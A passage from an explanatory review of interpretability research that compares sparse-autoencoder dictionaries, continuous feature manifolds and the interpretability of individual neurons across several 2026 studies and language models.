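Nobody knows M for a real network, and it is probably much larger than any dictionary. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of only m atoms still recovers the most common true atoms, provided that its error is close to the lowest possible and that it uses the right number of active atoms. They call this the recovery principle. It guarantees recovery of atom i if

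pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The guarantee is modest. If the shares fall off as 1/i², T(m) is about proportional to 1/m, and the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of m. A dictionary 32 times larger would then guarantee less than six times as many atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than the guaranteed number.

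Three predictions follow:

1. Many features in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary contains broad features and narrow ones together. If a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further.

The first and third predictions differ from what we would expect if the atoms tiled a manifold, since with more atoms on a circle, each covers a shorter arc.

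Peng and colleagues ran their tests on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two large embedding models that turn a whole text into one list of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained k-sparse autoencoders on the representations of 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms and k between 32 and 128. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

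In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6 percent of the atoms for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. The test of the second prediction used dictionaries of 16,384 atoms trained on five selections of data, such as texts from Wikipedia and texts from elsewhere. Any two of these dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 percent of their atoms. The test used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, as a comparison. PCA directions matched at most 15 percent of the time, with a median of 1 percent.

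### Could tiles pass the same test?

High persistence by this measure does not show that a feature is discrete, because atoms spaced around a continuous circle can also meet the 0.7 threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, and every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced atoms. Every atom in a ring of four would therefore have a match in a ring of 8, 24 or 48, and even in another ring of four rotated by 45 degrees.

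Peng and colleagues also matched features by how closely their activations correlated across texts, again with a threshold of 0.7. This test is harder for tiles to pass. If a circle is absent from most inputs, an atom in a ring of four correlates at no more than about 0.83 with the nearest atom in a ring of eight, and about 0.5 with the nearest in a ring of 24. By this measure, 59.7 percent of the Gemini features and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron features persisted. That is good evidence that most of these features do not keep dividing into finer tiles, but it does not explain the more than a third that failed to persist.

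PCA is a weak baseline because its directions must be perpendicular and cannot outnumber the dimensions. Artificial data with a known mix of atoms and manifolds would be a harder test. Peng and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with those of Bhalla and colleagues, who found that individual atoms matched poorly between autoencoders. But Bhalla and colleagues examined atoms that describe curved properties, whereas Peng and colleagues looked at whole dictionaries, in which such properties may be a small part.

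### Features that disappear and return

To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used labelled categories that nest inside one another: the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the biological classification of species. On average, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 atoms recovered the categories best at every level, broad and narrow. The feature for words that begin with "a" behaved as predicted in the Gemini dictionaries. The table gives the share of unseen words that activated it:

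| Atoms in dictionary | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" activated separate features instead of the general one. The largest dictionary contained both those narrower features and the general one.

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that each combine several true atoms. Suppose the true atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog". A dictionary with room for one direction learns mostly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves.

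The number of active atoms, k, matters as well as the size of the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small dictionaries as many active atoms as the largest one, the dip for "a" disappeared. Some of the splitting attributed to larger dictionaries may therefore come from setting k too low.

Nesting also weakens the claim that the directions are unique. If "cat" is active only when "pet" is, one can subtract some of the "pet" direction from the "cat" direction and raise the strength of "pet" for cats to compensate, leaving every representation unchanged. For nested features, Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee uniqueness only for the sets of inputs that activate them.

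First letters, cities and species are discrete categories, like digit labels. The test shows that sparse autoencoders can recover such categories at several levels. A similar test on a continuous quantity such as temperature or age, with narrow ranges nested inside broad ones, would provide more evidence about manifolds.

### Months and colours as overlapping atoms

Peng and colleagues examined dates and colours, two properties that usually appear as curves. They gave Gemini the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and selected twelve month-related features from the largest dictionary. They kept only each feature's strength and discarded its direction, so each date became a list of twelve numbers. PCA on these lists recovered the manifold of dates. The same method, applied to eight colour features, recovered the manifold of 374 vivid colours, which the model had received as the numerical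 codes used on web pages. They conclude that correlations between separate features can produce a manifold even if the features' directions are unrelated.

The months' features must overlap in when they are active to form a ring. If each feature were active only on its own month's dates, always at the same strength, every month would be equally far from every other. The January feature, for example, has to be partly active near the end of December or January. A sparse autoencoder that tiles a circle also produces overlapping features like these twelve, so the result fits both views. Bhalla and colleagues would call the tiling either shattering or dilution, depending on the overlap.

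The same eight colour features responded to colours in texts in several languages and in paintings, although the autoencoder had never been trained on the paintings. This is some evidence that the features are real units, but a stretch of a colour circle, such as the reds, could be just as useful across languages and images. Peng and colleagues also chose both sets of features by inspection, so their examples show that such features can occur but not how common they are.

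### Does the shape follow from co-occurrence?

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose a way to tell whether a ring consists of separate features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and turned each chunk of text into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of these words it contained. They trained the small network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct these lists.

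The features here are discrete by construction, since a word is either present or absent. Yet when the network had 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order. This order comes from the text, where "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". A ring of directions therefore does not prove that the underlying variable is continuous.

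In the pentagon arrangement described by Elhage and colleagues, overlap between feature directions caused only errors, which the ReLU had to remove. Overlap can be useful when features are correlated. For example, if the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often present too. In 81 percent of the test chunks containing "Beatles", the network restored the word better when given the surrounding words than when given the word alone.

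This arrangement depends on how few dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it made them perpendicular. Weight decay also encourages arrangements that use the correlations.

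Prieto and colleagues contrast such *presence-coding* features with *value-coding* features, which represent a number. To produce the second kind, they trained a network to give the direction from one large US city to another, such as north-west. Each of the 1,000 cities had its own learned representation, and each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The representations nevertheless contained a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities that it had not been fitted on, with an R² of 0.98. Another network learned addition that wraps round like a clock and developed circles, again without correlated inputs. Removing parts of the representations showed that both networks relied on these values:

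| Accuracy | Unchanged | Only value directions kept | Value directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Wrap-round addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

One criterion is whether the shape reflects features that are active together. If it does, it probably comes from separate features in superposition. If the shape appears even when the inputs are uncorrelated, the network has learned to represent a value because the task requires it.

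Co-occurrence cannot explain a shape that appears without it, but a shape that matches co-occurrence may also have another cause. Months appear together in text, for example, but Mistral and Llama also use the months' positions on a circle to calculate. The grid of arbitrary words that Wurgaft and colleagues taught Llama is ambiguous in the same way, because the prompts placed words that were neighbours on the grid next to each other. The curve of character counts probably represents a value, since a token can never have two counts at once.

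Representations of images can also resemble each other for a reason other than training. An image of a 7 has only one slant, so different slants cannot co-occur, but similar slants have similar representations even in an untrained network. The city experiment avoids this problem because each city starts with an arbitrary representation, so any resemblance between neighbouring cities has to come from training.

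Another possible test is to widen the network. A ring caused by superposition should fade in wider networks, as it did for the twelve artificial features, while a ring that a network needs for arithmetic should remain.

### Neurons with one main job

All these tests depend on directions that researchers fit to the representations. Another defence of discrete features uses the network's own neurons, which in a language model are the hidden units of the layers that alternate with attention layers. Neurons had a reputation for responding to unrelated things, and superposition was the usual explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

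In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. The main figures come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and the audits count each sign as a separate pole. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These figures vary with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as one job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

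Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows in small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the photograph classifier with the curve detectors, using later architectural improvements but keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. According to Africa's (2026) summary in *David Africa's Shortform*, layers with very few neurons also stayed interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

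In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what activates each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped each neuron's roles into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

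The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

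Random text makes the test easy, because even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would rule out most of it. Passages about neighbouring states would be a stricter test. The simulation is better evidence because it has to predict the activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic judged neurons by what they add to the model's representation instead of by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly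 the same meaning across most layers.

### One job does not mean one value

These results support the claim that a person can describe what most neurons do, but they do not show that the neurons represent something discrete. For example, "curves at about this angle" is a good description of one curve detector in InceptionV1, but the ten detectors together represent a continuous orientation. The layer 14 neurons in Qwen2.5 that respond to limited ranges of numbers are another example. A neuron for line positions between 35 and 55 characters could pass all three description tests.

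Neurons that each have one fixed role can together represent a continuous property such as slant. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the representation. One neuron can therefore move the representation only along a straight line, but several neurons whose active ranges overlap can trace a curve. In the made-up example of the slanted 7s, suppose one neuron adds u, "upright", and another adds v, "leaning right". As the 7 tilts from 0° to 30°, the first neuron's activation falls smoothly and the second's rises, and the sum of their contributions follows a quarter circle.

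Removing weak activations would barely disturb this code. At a slant of 28°, the activations are 0.10 and 0.99. Setting the weaker one to zero moves the representation to the position for 30°, an error of 2°. The small loss in Tigges and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with continuous values.

Some of Cammarata's observations resemble tuning. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as a curve detector responds weakly to nearby angles. In smaller versions of InceptionV1, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in larger versions several neurons respond to specific kinds. Similarly, when more units tile a curve, each covers a narrower range. But "car" and "sports car" could also be broad and narrow discrete categories, so the observation fits either view. It would help to vary one property continuously, plot the responses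 of all the neurons that react to it, and test whether later layers use the values between the neurons' peak responses.

The neuron studies are also more compatible with superposition than the essay's argument implies. Across all its layers, a large language model has far more neurons than there are dimensions in the representation they add to, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has only one function.

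### Ordinary text and larger models

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user testingthewaters (2026), questions whether Goodfire's results would hold beyond familiar text. Researchers want to interpret models partly to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail. The post proposes testing the descriptions on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random nonsense, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safeguards.

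The objection is also relevant to the shape of features. Continuous codes have appeared most clearly in tasks such as counting characters, calculating dates and learning a new grid from a prompt. If ordinary text seldom involves such tasks, a sample of it will produce few strong activations in the neurons used for them.

No reply from Goodfire appears under the post. The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study covers some less ordinary cases, using different models and measures. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. These results suggest that the descriptions are useful outside everyday text, but do not show that they are as accurate there.

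A second criticism concerns the choice of model. The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single one, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group found how many neurons it had to keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In the four families of ordinary models, without a router, the number grew with size:

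| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell over the same range, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, but a complete account of one prediction still involves more neurons in larger models. A person could not follow an explanation that lists 286,000 active neurons, even if each had a clear description. Much of the remaining work would be to find which neurons act together, and some of those groups may represent continuous values.

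The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron in one group receives only the tokens that the router sends there. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice of group depends much less on the token. It has announced a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90 percent.
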